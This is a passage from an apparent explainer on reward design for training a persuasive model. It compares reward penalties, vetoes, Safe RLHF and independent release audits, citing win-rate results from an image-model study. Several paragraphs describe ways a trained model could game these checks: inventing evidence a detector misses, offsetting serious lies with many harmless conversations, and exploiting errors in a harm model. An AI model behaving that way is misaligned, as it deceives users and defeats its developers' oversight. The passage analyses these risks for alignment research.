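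Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, compared the two methods on an image generator. Training on predicted human preferences had led it to add garbled text and make illustrations look like photographs. When they added detectors for these faults as another component of the reward, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 52.6% of the time. This rose to 63.5% when a detected fault instead cancelled any positive preference reward and avoiding faults added no reward. With a different model of human preferences, the judge preferred the trained model 41.9% of the time under the first method and 57.1% under the second.

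However, a version trained without detectors did about as well as the one with the veto (64.2% and 58.1%), so the experiment mainly shows that adding the detectors as a bonus did harm. A veto can also do harm where it doesn't belong. With one of the two preference models, applying the detectors to every request, including requests for photographs, reduced the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. Each result comes from a single training run.

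False alarms are a bigger problem for a veto than for a small penalty. If one true claim in twenty is wrongly flagged, as assumed earlier, and the errors are independent, an honest explanation with twenty true claims has a 64% chance of losing its whole reward.

The persuader also trains on any veto inside the reward, so it can learn to invent evidence that the detector misses. Safe RLHF is a compromise that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping average harm below a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this method and later versions with stricter guarantees. Because the limit applies to the average, a persuader could offset a few serious lies with many harmless conversations. It could also still exploit errors in the harm model.

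An independent auditor with a veto judges a whole version of the persuader when the developer is deciding whether to release it. The training algorithm never receives the result, so it can't reinforce whatever fooled the auditor. But a failure also gives the persuader nothing to learn from and may waste a month's work, which is a good reason to include moderate penalties for obvious faults in the reward as well.

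For a truth-shift reward, the independent veto seems better for the most important checks. A follow-up survey of 2,734 people can't score every conversation in a training run, but it can inform the decision whether to release a version. The veto still depends on the developer being willing to hold back a version that fails. A developer who makes a small change after each failure and asks for another audit is slowly training on the audit.
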